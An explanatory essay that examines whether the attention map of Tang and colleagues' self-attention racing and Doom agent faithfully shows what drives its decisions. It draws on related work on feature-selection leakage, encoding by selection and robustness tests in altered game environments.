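In the racing game, CarRacing, the track is made of tiles. A car earns 1,000 points for visiting all of them and loses 0.1 points per time step, with a limit of 1,000 steps, so a car that visits every tile in 860 steps scores 914. In the *Doom* game, DoomTakeCover, the agent can move left, move right or stand still, and earns one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100.

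Tang and colleagues compared their agent with four others. The world model compresses each image and predicts what comes next, and a small controller uses the result to choose an action. The genetic algorithm and Deep Innovation Protection evolve a network with the same structure as the world model. PPO is a widely used gradient-based method. The table gives average scores over 100 test episodes, with standard deviations.

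| Agent | Weights | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to count as solved | | 900 | 750 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | – |
| Deep Innovation Protection | 4,733,485 | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | – |
| Attention bottleneck | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |

The agent solves both games, and kachayev's version scored 903 ± 12 on CarRacing with the same settings. The claim that the agent outperformed existing methods is better supported for racing than for *Doom*, where scores vary so much that its 33-point lead over the world model means little. When Tang and colleagues ran the world model themselves, it averaged 959 instead of the published 1,092. They suspect the variation comes from fireballs that approach from outside the agent's view.

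The paper's figure of "1000x fewer parameters" is correct when the bottlenecked agent is compared with the world model and agents that share its structure, but PPO's network is only about 120 times as large. It is still impressive that the agent can play these games well with so little information and a controller that never receives pixels. But we can't tell from a high score whether the attention map shows what drives the agent's decisions.

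### What the designers claim about the map

Tang and colleagues say that the agent's policy is "directly interpretable in pixel space" and that displaying the selected patches makes its decisions easier for people to understand. They also say that the agent attends only to visual spots critical to the task, and that it has learned "not only *where* but also *what* to attend to". In their blog post, Tang and Ha call the display a powerful tool for analysing and debugging an agent during development.

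The design guarantees the selection claim because the map shows the patches that supplied the coordinates. The claim that those patches are critical to the task is a relevance claim.

The evidence for that comes from looking at the patches. They mark road borders and fireballs, and they also mark the wall when the *Doom* agent nears a corner of the room. The agent then changes how it dodges instead of getting stuck.

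Tang and colleagues recorded patch importance in 20 test episodes and drew a histogram of the top 5% of scores. The distributions were similar across episodes, which they take to mean that the agent's behaviour is coherent and stable. They also displayed sample patches from different parts of the range. The highest-scoring patches showed the red and white markers at the turns in the racing game and fire in *Doom*. Patches near the 5% mark showed road borders and wall textures, and patches with scores close to zero were mostly featureless.

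The histogram shows that the attention step ranks patches by their contents in a consistent and sensible way, but the analysis doesn't include the controller's actions. Part of the range also lies outside the map, which covers only the top ten of 529 patches, or just under 2%. A patch near the 5% mark would typically rank about 26th in its frame and never reach the controller.

The squares move before a turn because the markers at the turn have come into view and score highly. The attention step has no memory and no access to the controller's state, so this movement doesn't show that the agent is planning to turn, even though it resembles a driver looking into a bend. The controller may well use the squares' new positions to prepare the turn, but the map for that frame would look the same if it didn't.

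All of this evidence shows only that the map matches human intuition. That makes the map plausible, since squares on random patches of grass would have cast doubt on it. Tang and colleagues also ran the agent in altered versions of both games, which tests more than whether the map looks right.

Their reliance on inspection is not unusual. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) found that only 55 of 238 papers tested their explanations on users. A user study of this agent would show whether the map helps people predict what the car will do, but not whether the map is faithful.

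### A successor that selects regions

Square patches are an arbitrary way to divide a picture, since a single square may contain road, grass and part of a kerb. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a later agent that chooses among objects found by a large, pre-trained segmentation model. Pinto and Tavares used a method that needs less computation, in which the attention step chooses among proto-objects, connected regions of roughly uniform appearance that may not correspond to whole objects.

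Their agent first adjusts the colours with a small learned filter and reduces each of the three colour channels to on or off, so the picture has at most eight colours. Each connected area of one colour becomes a region. The agent describes each region with 11 numbers, including its colour, its area, the position of its centre, and the width and height of the box around it. A racing frame averages about 13 regions, compared with 529 patches.

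The agent then scores the regions much as the patch agent scores patches, using keys and queries of only two numbers each. The 11 numbers describing each region include its position, so two identical-looking regions in different places can now receive different importance. The agent keeps one region and passes the coordinates of its centre to a 16-unit LSTM controller, which gets two numbers per frame instead of twenty. The whole agent has 1,406 weights, 62% fewer than the patch agent.

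Pinto and Tavares couldn't afford the original amount of training, so they halved the number of generations, candidates and rounds per candidate, and retrained the patch agent under the same conditions. These are the average scores over 400 test episodes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, ten selected | 888.7 ± 5.8 | 959 ± 59 |
| Proto-objects, one selected | 910.4 ± 1.3 | 931 ± 57 |
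| Proto-objects, ten selected | – | 1,193 ± 75 |

With one region, the new agent clearly beat the retrained patch agent at racing and roughly tied with it at *Doom* (p = 0.41). The original patch agent scored 914 at racing, so this result doesn't show that regions beat fully trained patches. The new agent took 36.5 hours to train for racing on an ordinary processor, compared with 97 hours on a graphics card for the patch agent. A version with ten regions did significantly better at *Doom*, but it also had a larger filter and longer keys and queries, so the extra regions may not explain the whole gain.

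In the racing game, the new agent selects the smaller area of grass, whose centre usually lies in the direction the car has to turn. A car can drive just as well using the position of this grass as it can using the road border, which is the more intuitive cue and the one the patch agent's map suggests. The two cues are related, because the road border determines the shape of the grass and therefore where its centre lies. Still, several quite different maps can accompany good driving, so a map's agreement with intuition is weak evidence that the agent needs what the map shows.

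The *Doom* agent with one region ignores the fireballs. It tracks the rightmost monster and moves rhythmically from left to right, which works because the monsters aim at the agent's position when they fire. Pinto and Tavares point out that the patch agent scores about the same, though its map marks fireballs and walls. They suggest that the patch agent's controller might also be relying on regular movement and ignoring the fireballs' coordinates.

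They didn't test this, and two agents can reach the same score by different methods. Their ten-region agent seems to react more to fireballs, and it scores higher. Still, everything on the patch agent's map is consistent with the suggestion. The white squares on the fireballs show that their positions reached the controller, and an agent that never tracks a fireball can survive for about as long.

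## Can parts of the image outside the map change the decision?

Yes, but only by changing which patches the attention step selects, or the order in which it ranks them. This follows from the design. Let $X_t$ be the picture at step $t$, $s_t$ the ordered list of ten positions that the attention step picks from it, and $m_{t-1}$ the controller's memory from the step before. The agent computes

$$s_t = \text{top10}(X_t), \qquad (a_t, m_t) = \text{controller}(s_t, m_{t-1})$$

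where $a_t$ is the action. The picture appears only in the first equation. If two pictures give the same list and the memory is the same, the action is the same, however much the pictures differ. Someone could repaint all the grass, and as long as the same ten patches came out on top in the same order, the car would steer exactly as before.

The controller receives the positions of the selected patches but not their contents, so repainting the inside of a white square also has no effect on the action if the patch keeps its rank. Pixels on and off the map therefore both influence the action through the patch ranking, but changing a selected patch is more likely to alter that ranking because a patch's own content has the most effect on its importance.

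This route is open to almost every pixel. If the first patch starts in the top left corner, the last one ends at pixel 95 of 96 in each direction. The patches then miss only a one-pixel strip along the right and bottom edges, which is 191 of the 9,216 pixels.

### Voting and competing for votes

An unselected patch can affect the ranking because it has a vote of its own, and because it competes with the other patches for theirs. An invented example with four patches shows how the vote matters. Suppose the agent keeps only one patch:

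| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vote of B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vote of C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vote of D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patch importance | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A wins, and the controller receives A's position. If D's pixels change so that its vote becomes 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, A falls to 1.3, B rises to 1.9, and the controller receives B's position instead. The pixels of A and B haven't changed. D's importance is still 0.4, so D appears on neither map. Anyone comparing the two maps would see the white square move from A to B and probably look for the reason in A or B.

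Such a change is possible in the real agent because the vote a patch casts is computed from its key, the votes it attracts are computed from its query, and the key and query come from separate tables of weights. Most changes to the pixels alter both, but many alter only the key, because a patch has 147 pixel values and its query has only four numbers.

Competition can also change the winner. Suppose D changes from the original example so that it gives itself 0.64 of its own vote instead of 0.1, while the other patches vote as before. Because the shares in a row must add up to one, the softmax shrinks D's other three shares in proportion, to 0.24, 0.08 and 0.04. A, which got much of its total from D's vote, drops to 1.34. B drops less, to 1.38, and wins. D now has 0.94, still too little to put it on the map.

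Pinto and Tavares describe what may be a real case in their racing agent, which steers by the smaller area of grass. During training, the agent learned to distinguish the red corner markings from the track. They suggest that the markings can strengthen the correct choice by voting for the grass next to them. If so, the markings help steer the car even though the map shows only grass. Pinto and Tavares didn't test this by removing the markings.

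### One patch and a whole background

D has a quarter of the votes in the four-patch example, but a patch in the real patch agent has only one vote in 529. By moving its whole vote from one patch to another, it can change the gap between those two by at most 2. If the top ten patches collected half of all the votes, they would average about 26 each, and a single vote would matter only when the tenth and eleventh were almost level. A patch that draws many votes away from others also becomes important itself, and if it draws enough of them, it appears on the map.

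A background is different because its patches change together. A key is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the same change of colour shifts the key of every plain grass patch by the same amount. Identical grass patches also cast identical votes, wherever they are in the image. Suppose grass fills 400 patches, and a new shade makes each of them move 1% of its vote from one patch on the road edge to another. The first patch's total falls by 4 and the second's rises by 4, so the gap between them changes by 8. A single grass patch would change the gap by only 0.02.

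Objects fall in between. A roadside sign 20 pixels across touches between 36 and 49 patches, because neighbouring patches overlap. A single object can matter much more with Pinto and Tavares' regions, because each region has about a thirteenth of the votes in a racing frame.

A new background may leave the action unchanged. If the grass takes votes from all the leading patches equally, their order stays the same. The design allows a change of background to reach the controller, but we need experiments to find out how often it does and how much damage results.

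### Earlier frames and the order of the squares

The map for one frame also leaves out the controller's memory. Suppose a change to an unselected patch causes B to be selected instead of A in one frame, and the next frame is identical in both cases. The maps for the next frame are also identical, but the controller's memory differs, so its action may differ. By then, the action in the earlier frame may also have left the car in a slightly different position.

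These agents rely heavily on memory. Tang and Ha compare the controller's task to that of a baseball batter, who has to follow the ball over time to predict where it will be. Pinto and Tavares think their agent can manage with one region per frame because the controller keeps information from earlier frames. Their *Doom* agent moves rhythmically, so no single map could explain why it is going left at a given moment.

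The order of the ten positions also matters, because the controller has a separate pair of inputs for each rank, with its own weights. If the third and fourth patches swap places, the controller receives the same twenty numbers in different slots and may act differently. In the voting example, an agent that kept two patches would select A and B both before and after the change to D, so the two maps would differ only in which square was whiter.

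Pinto and Tavares point out that order could also tell the controller what each pair of coordinates refers to. If the attention step always ranked grass first and track second, the controller could treat the first pair as grass and the second as track. They note that the agent would have to learn this in addition to everything else. Shades of white show the order in principle, but few people watching a video of the game could read ten ranks from them.

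### Squares that may do nothing

The attention step passes on the ten highest-ranked patches in every frame, even if only three of them are useful.

When the *Doom* screen shows no fireballs, the one-region version of Pinto and Tavares' agent still has to select a region, and it can select a piece of wall. They suspect that the controller had to learn to ignore these pieces, and that this extra work partly explains why this version did worse than the one with ten regions. On such a frame, the map would highlight a wall that has no effect on the action.

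The portrait on the status panel in *Doom* is a harder case. Tang and colleagues suspect that it serves as an anchor for judging distances, but the panel doesn't move, so a panel patch that always has the same rank always supplies the same two numbers. The controller multiplies each input by a weight $w$ and adds a constant $b$. When the input is always $c$, the result $wc + b$ is another constant, which the controller could have learned without the panel. The controller also already receives a fireball's position in screen coordinates, so it doesn't need a second point to measure from.

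The panel could still be informative if its rank changes. When a fireball comes into view, it may push a panel patch down the list or off it, so the controller receives other coordinates in that slot. The panel would then be a placeholder whose presence indicates that nothing more important is on the screen. But the map would look the same if the panel only attracted votes through its strong contrasts, and evolution left it on the list because the agent scored well anyway.

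Covering the panel wouldn't show whether the agent uses information from it either. Another patch would take the panel's place, and the controller would receive coordinates new to that slot. The agent might then play worse even if the panel had given it no information about the game. Changing a region can therefore change the action even when the region supplies no information the agent needs.

Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, trained the same design to navigate three-dimensional mazes. Versions that received only colour images were more distracted by wall patterns and by the score panels at the bottom of the screen than versions that also received depth. This judgement comes from looking at the maps, which show where the squares fell but not whether the controller used them.

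Other results from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that ten patches are often more than such an agent needs. Versions that selected five patches scored higher than versions that selected ten, although they did worse in unfamiliar mazes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that overlapping patches can cluster on one part of the image, so that several of the ten give roughly the same position. Versions without overlap scored as high as any others.

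### Encoding by selection

In the cases so far, the unselected patches affected the action by changing which of several plausible patches were selected. More troublingly, the attention step could compute the decision from the whole image and encode it in its choice of patches. Researchers have found this extreme case of encoding by selection in other systems.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems made of two networks. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, such as pixels. A predictor receives only those features and predicts the class. The two are trained together to classify correctly, with a limit or penalty on the number of features selected. The selected features are supposed to explain the prediction.

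A method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on images of handwritten digits with a single selected pixel. One pixel contains almost no information about which digit it comes from. The selector had identified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixel.

To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. It learns what the visible pixels reveal about the digit, but not the selector's code. The table compares the two predictors on the same selections. BASE-X and INVASE also train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections, which prevents the predictor from learning a code from the selector.

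| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so the pixel L2X selected was almost useless without the code. The paper also proves that the training rewards this behavior. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature adds a penalty, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

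In a less extreme form of this problem, the selector leaves out the part of the input that determines which other parts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain, where a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the blood test to choose the right image but leave the test out of its selection. In their artificial data, the jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did. The red corner markings would play the same role as the blood test if they determine which grass the racing agent selects.

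REAL-X only partly solves this problem. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) built images from four patches, where the colour of one patch determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal picture. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image. A tight limit on the number of patches can therefore cause this kind of omission even without a code learned in training.

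The problem also affects systems that classify texts, which often highlight a few words and pass only those to the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of this design as "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested whether the highlighting carries information by itself. They removed all the words, kept only the positions the selector had chosen, and trained another network to predict the system's decision from them. For one system that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the network was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For a system whose two parts were trained separately, it was right 54% of the time. They note that the predictor could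 have used the pattern of positions, but that this result doesn't prove it did.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) makes more careful claims. Its method covers parts of an image with noise before a classifier receives it. The paper claims that the uncovered regions are sufficient for the prediction, but the masks aren't meant to recover everything that contributed to it. The shape of the mask might also help the classifier, so the result doesn't show whether the uncovered pixels alone would have been enough.

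### When does a selection leak?

Puli and colleagues distinguish two ways a selection can inform a predictor, through the values it shows and through the choice of which values to show. An explanation "encodes" if that choice adds information about the label that the values don't contain. In the racing agent, only the choice reaches the predictor.

An attention map is misleading when the choice of what it shows depends partly on things it leaves out, but it needn't be if that choice depends only on things it shows, such as road edges. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition, which is that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects.

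Their simplest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to give their sum. They can be thought of as two coins:

| First coin, second coin | What the selector shows | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First coin is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second coin is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second coin is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If the selector shows only that the second coin is 0, anyone who knows the selector's rule can tell that the sum is 1, because it shows nothing when both coins are 0. Someone who didn't know the rule couldn't tell whether the sum was 0 or 1. The predictor is right every time, even though it receives fewer than half of the coins.

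The racing agent's attention step violates the condition. In the voting example, both pictures contain the same patch A, but the attention step selects A in only one of them. One such pair is enough to prove leakage. However, almost any ranking violates the condition. For example, a selector that always shows the brightest pixel also reveals that no other pixel is brighter. A violation therefore proves that unselected patches can matter, but not how much they matter.

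Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector whose choices can't be affected by features it never selects, because it never has access to them. It makes its first choice without any information about the input, uses what it has selected to choose what to look at next, and never takes a choice back. The racing agent instead processes every patch before choosing ten, so the patches it leaves out can affect the choice.

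Another proposed remedy is to hide which features were selected. *Hide&Seek* (2026) replaces the unselected features with realistic values drawn to fit the selected ones, so that the predictor can't tell which values are real. The argument in its appendix assumes that the set of selected features is fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where the hidden values help determine that set. With the coins above, filling in the hidden values at random would produce two ones 31% of the time instead of 25%, so the predictor's input would still carry some information about how the selector chooses. The racing agent couldn't use this remedy anyway, because its controller receives only the selector's choice and would have no input if that were hidden.

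*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary in models that base their predictions on concepts people understand, such as "round" or "striped". When the listed concepts don't contain everything needed for the task, a model without leakage will be inaccurate. The racing agent likewise needs information to pass through its selections to drive at all. This supports the design as a way of driving well, but explaining the agent's decisions still requires knowing what leaked.

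### How much could ten positions carry?

There is plenty of room for a code. The first patch can be any of 529, the second any of the remaining 528, and so on, which gives

$$529 \times 528 \times \dots \times 520 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{27}$$

ordered lists. A choice among $n$ options can carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. These lists can therefore carry about 90 bits per frame, or about 69 if the order is ignored. The *Doom* agent chooses among three actions, which takes at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The list has room for the action 57 times over.

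In the digit experiment, choosing one pixel out of 784 could carry 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The selector therefore had about three times the capacity it needed to encode the digit in its choice of pixel, and it did so. An attention step with 90 bits available could in principle decide to move left and select ten patches that stand for "left", so that the controller only had to decode the selection. The attention step and controller in the racing and *Doom* agents also evolve together, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the codes to this kind of joint training.

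### What this attention step cannot encode

Capacity is only an upper limit, though, and the attention step in the racing agent is far weaker than the selectors that learned codes. The digit selectors had three hidden layers of 200 units each. This attention step has only 1,184 weights and, more importantly, no information about where patches are. Writing $k(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the key and query of a patch with content $x$, its importance is

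$$I(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{529} \frac{e^{k(x_i) \cdot q(x)/\sqrt{147}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{529} e^{k(x_i) \cdot q(x_j)/\sqrt{147}}}$$

A patch's importance depends on its own content and the contents of all 529 patches, but not on their positions, so shuffling the patches would not change the importance of any of them.

This rules out many codes. To dodge a fireball, the agent needs to know which side it is on. Identical fireball patches on the left and right have the same importance, and swapping one with a patch of wall on the other side doesn't change any patch's total. The attention step therefore can't work out which way to dodge from the layout of the scene and send that as a code. It can send the fireball's position, and the controller has to work out which way to dodge. The attention step also has no memory, so it can't encode anything about earlier frames.

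A patch's contents give some hints about its position. A patch with grass on the left and road on the right looks different from its mirror image, which is presumably how the racing agent can favour the left side of the road without direct information about which side is which. But patches are only seven pixels wide, so these clues are local.

Unselected patches can thus affect the choice through their content and number, but not through their arrangement. Adding, enlarging or repainting the roadside sign, for example, could change the votes and so the steering. Moving it four pixels along a stretch of plain grass would change nothing if it stayed off the map, because the picture would still contain the same collection of patches. If the sign got onto the map, the controller would receive its position.

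This makes a full code for the action unlikely in the patch agent, and quite implausible in *Doom*. It applies less to Pinto and Tavares' successor, because the description of each region includes its position. Simpler forms of encoding also remain possible. When Tang and colleagues trained an agent against a background of random noise, the squares it attended to never fell on the road. It apparently found the lane from how many squares fell on each side, so the road affected its steering even though the map showed no attention there.

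Nobody can tell from the architecture how much of this happens in the agent trained on ordinary grass. An evaluator like EVAL-X wouldn't help much, because it compares a code with the visible contents, and this controller receives none. Even a successful evaluator might be fooled. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed ten-word highlights that encoded a model's predictions for film reviews, and they scored 83.7% on the EVAL-X test, high enough to escape detection.

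### Which claims the design guarantees

The claim that the map shows which patches were selected still holds, as long as the map marks the same number of patches as the controller received. Not all maps do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate their agent with a real-world photograph on which it marks 80 patches, although the agents they compare select only five or ten. The photograph shows how the attention step ranks parts of the scene, but most of the marked patches would not have reached a controller.

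A single attention map doesn't show everything that can change the action. Unselected patches can change it by affecting which patches are selected, and earlier frames can change it through the controller's memory. But if the controller starts every episode with the same memory, the full sequence of ranked selections since the start determines every action. A recording of all the maps, with the ranks marked, therefore contains everything the controller received. It doesn't show why the attention step made those selections.

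Nothing in the design ensures that a patch marked on the map affects the decision. Evolution could have zeroed all 128 weights that connect the tenth patch to the controller, and the map would still show a tenth white square.

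## What happened to the map when the agent's surroundings were changed?

Tang and colleagues ran their trained agents in altered versions of both games without retraining them. If the racing agent steers only by the edge of the road, changes to the rest of the scene should barely affect its score.

"Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents" describes three changes to CarRacing. The first made the road and the grass lighter or darker, by separate random amounts, at the start of each race. The second put black bars over the left and right sides of the picture, each 7.5% of its width. The third added a red blob that stayed ahead and to the right of the car. The three changes to DoomTakeCover were higher walls, a different floor texture, and a blue panel of text near the top of the screen. All of the changes were chosen to keep the task the same and hide no critical information.

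The tables give average scores over 100 episodes, with standard deviations.

| CarRacing | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Attention bottleneck | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

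| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |
| Attention bottleneck | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |

The world model lost about three quarters of its *Doom* score in every test, so these changes are large enough to break an agent that depends on the overall look of the scene. Tang and colleagues suggest that it fails because it learned to reconstruct whole pictures, so its compressed description of the scene includes things like the walls, and changing them gives its controller misleading input.

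The paper says that the baselines fail while the bottlenecked agent copes, but the blob hardly affected two of those baselines, PPO and the genetic algorithm. So an agent evidently doesn't need a bottleneck to cope with that change.

### Which drops are real?

*Doom* scores vary enormously between episodes, so even an average over 100 of them is imprecise. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For the difference between two averages, the squares of their standard errors add up. For the hanging text, that gives

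$$\sqrt{\frac{589^2}{100} + \frac{627^2}{100}} \approx 86$$

The 90-point drop is about one standard error, and chance often produces a gap that large. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 79 points to a loss of 259. The text may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the agent's score by almost a quarter. The 5-point drop with the new floor is just as uncertain. With the higher walls, the score dropped 191 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is probably a real effect. That wouldn't contradict the map, because the squares sometimes mark walls.

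The racing scores vary much less, and all three drops from 914 are larger than chance would normally produce. But the 914 baseline may itself be high by chance. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) ran the agent through 2 million unaltered races in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* and got 903 ± 49. Tang and Ha (2021) report 901 for the same design in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*. Compared with 903, the scores with the bars and the blob show no clear drop, but the score with altered colours is still 37 points lower, which is more than three standard errors.

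The colour test was also the only racing test that changed the road. The code behind these tests, Tang's *car racing*, normally gives the road and the grass the same amounts of red and blue, so they differ only in green. At the most extreme shift, they have the same amount of green and differ in red and blue instead. The standard deviation rose from 15 to 112, so some races must have gone much worse than others, presumably those with an unlucky pair of shades. The lighter squares of grass, which cover a quarter of the field, never changed colour.

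### What the scores leave open

These results support a limited version of the completeness claim. The racing agent's score doesn't depend much on the sides of the picture or on a blob beside the road, and the *Doom* agent's score probably doesn't depend heavily on the floor.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods" and that they left the properties of the objects of interest alone. They think their agent might have done as badly as the others, or worse, if they had changed those properties.

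The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the regions the map highlights are relevant to the agent's decisions. Nobody altered the fireballs to find out whether the *Doom* agent responds to them. If it relies mainly on moving back and forth, as Pinto and Tavares suspect, it would survive with a new floor or a hanging text regardless of what its attention step selected.

The score is also a coarse measure of the blob's influence. A car loses 10 points for each 1% of the track it misses, and one that swerves slightly because of the blob may not miss any. Tang and colleagues compare only the scores. To find out whether the blob influenced the steering, researchers would have to compare the selected patches and the actions on the same frames with and without it.

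### A false lane and a cat

Other changes made the agent fail. In one, the researchers drew a second lane beside the real one and changed the amount of blue in its colour. The white squares moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the selected squares affect the car's steering. When the researchers changed which squares the attention step selected, the car followed the new ones. The colour didn't help the controller because it receives only positions, so it can't tell the edge of a bluish lane from the edge of a grey one. The attention step does receive the colours and could have ranked the false lane lower, but it was never rewarded for doing so in training.

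The researchers also replaced the grass with a video of a cat. The squares settled on the cat's white belly, and the car stopped. The paper says that the agent "stops to look at the cat", but the controller received only the coordinates of the belly. It presumably treated them as the positions of road edges, and they were too different from real ones for it to drive sensibly.

In a similar test in their 2021 paper, Tang and Ha replaced the grass with four different pictures, and the agent's average score fell from 901 to between −56 and −107. A car that stands still for the full 1,000 steps loses 100 points, and the game's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, lists a further 100-point penalty for driving far off the track. So these scores mean that the car covered almost none of the track.

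In an ordinary race the map leaves the grass dark, but replacing the grass left the agent unable to drive. The grass therefore influences the steering, probably by being dull. As long as it attracts few votes, the road edges get the most, and almost any busier background would take their place. The map does not show this in an ordinary race. Once the cat appears, though, the map directly shows the cause of the failure, so Tang and Ha are right to call it a debugging tool in their blog post.

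In 2021 Tang and Ha found a partial fix by adding an attention layer that processes the image before the selection step. The new agent scored 801 on grass and 646, 503, 661 and 171 on the four pictures. Its selection step picks ten entries from a grid of 1,024 codes, but each code can mix information from the whole image, so the selected entries no longer correspond to places in the scene. Tang and Ha instead draw the map from the added layer. That layer uses soft attention, so the map's dark regions may still have affected the agent's decisions.

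### Driving on noise

The most revealing test replaced the grass with random noise. The code draws a new random pattern for every frame and paints the plain grey road over it. The agent trained on grass selected only patches of noise and scored −58. Tang and colleagues then trained agents from scratch on the noisy background, with different numbers of selected patches. These agents also selected only noise, but they could drive.

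| Agent | Patches selected | Score on noise | Approximate share of track covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on grass | 10 | −58 ± 12 | 4% |
| Trained on noise | 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% |
| Trained on noise | 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% |
| Trained on noise | 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% |

The last column follows from the scoring rule, assuming that the car used all 1,000 steps and never left the playing field.

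These agents must be getting information about where the road is, even though their attention maps highlight the noise instead. They cover two thirds of a track they haven't seen before, and because the tracks are random, they couldn't have memorized the route. The noise can't be guiding them either, because it changes randomly with every frame and contains no information about the track.

The map also doesn't show whether the agent can drive. With ten patches, the agent trained on grass and the one trained on noise both produce maps with white squares scattered over the noise and none on the road, yet one agent scores −58 and the other 577.

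A better explanation is that the controller can steer towards the gap that the selected patches leave where the road is. The controller receives only the patches' positions, so their texture can't affect the steering. The patches can fall anywhere on the noise, but the road is the only large area without noise that moves around the screen as the car drives.

The road thus influences the steering by keeping squares away. If someone painted noise over the road, squares could land there and the gap would disappear. This is encoding by selection, in which the information is carried by what the attention step doesn't select. The map contains that information in the dark areas, which viewers normally take to be irrelevant.

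### Why the squares avoid the road

Tang and colleagues thought that selecting fewer patches might force the attention step onto the road, but the five selected patches still fell on noise. The reason may lie in how a patch's importance is calculated. Within one frame, it is a sum of exponentials, each of a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. This function curves upwards, so the importance of a weighted average of patches can't exceed the same weighted average of their individual importances.

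On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise averages 0.5, the panel at the bottom of the screen is mostly 0, and the road is 0.4. A plain road patch is therefore a blend of 80% average noise and 20% black. If $\bar{I}$ is the average importance of the noise patches, then to a close approximation

$$I(\text{road}) \le 0.8\,\bar{I}(\text{noise}) + 0.2\,I(\text{black})$$

A plain road patch can't rank above both the black panel and the average noise patch, whatever the evolved weights are. Only ten patches are selected, and there are many black patches and hundreds of noise patches, so a plain road patch has almost no chance of being selected. This argument doesn't cover patches on the edge of the road, which are part noise and could in principle rank higher.

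### How much the gap reveals

Ten squares could locate a road by how they divide between the left and right halves of the picture, as a rough calculation shows. By the dimensions in the code, a straight road is about 21 pixels wide in a picture 96 pixels wide, which leaves 75 pixels of noise. If each square is equally likely to fall anywhere on the noise, then with the road in the middle, five squares fall on each half on average. If the road lies 10 pixels further left, the left half has 27.5 pixels of noise and the right half 47.5, so on average 3.7 squares fall on the left and 6.3 on the right.

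One frame is a weak clue, because the count on each side varies by about 1.6 squares by chance. But the noise changes with every frame, so the controller can use its memory to average over several frames. The clue also strengthens in proportion to the square root of the number of squares. With 20 squares, the same shift of the road moves the average count by 2.7, against a chance variation of 2.2. This fits the rise in scores from 452 to 660.

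The calculation is generous, because neighbouring patches overlap and so tend to be selected together. The rise in scores could also have other causes. An agent that selects more patches has a larger controller. Tang and colleagues also give only one score for each number of patches, so some of the difference may come from luck in training.

### What is known and what is guessed

Tang and colleagues observed where the squares fell and how well the agents drove. One can only infer that the controller gets its information about the road from the positions of the squares, but the inference is strong because the controller receives nothing else from the picture. One could test it by feeding the controller positions recorded in a different race. If the car still covered two thirds of the track, the inference would be wrong.

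How the controller uses the positions is much less certain. In the web version of their paper, Tang and colleagues say it appears to have learned to avoid the places where the squares fall. In the blog post, Tang and Ha say it appears to estimate where the lane is from the number of squares on the left and right of the screen. Both explanations fit the videos, and neither the paper nor the post reports a measurement that would distinguish between them.

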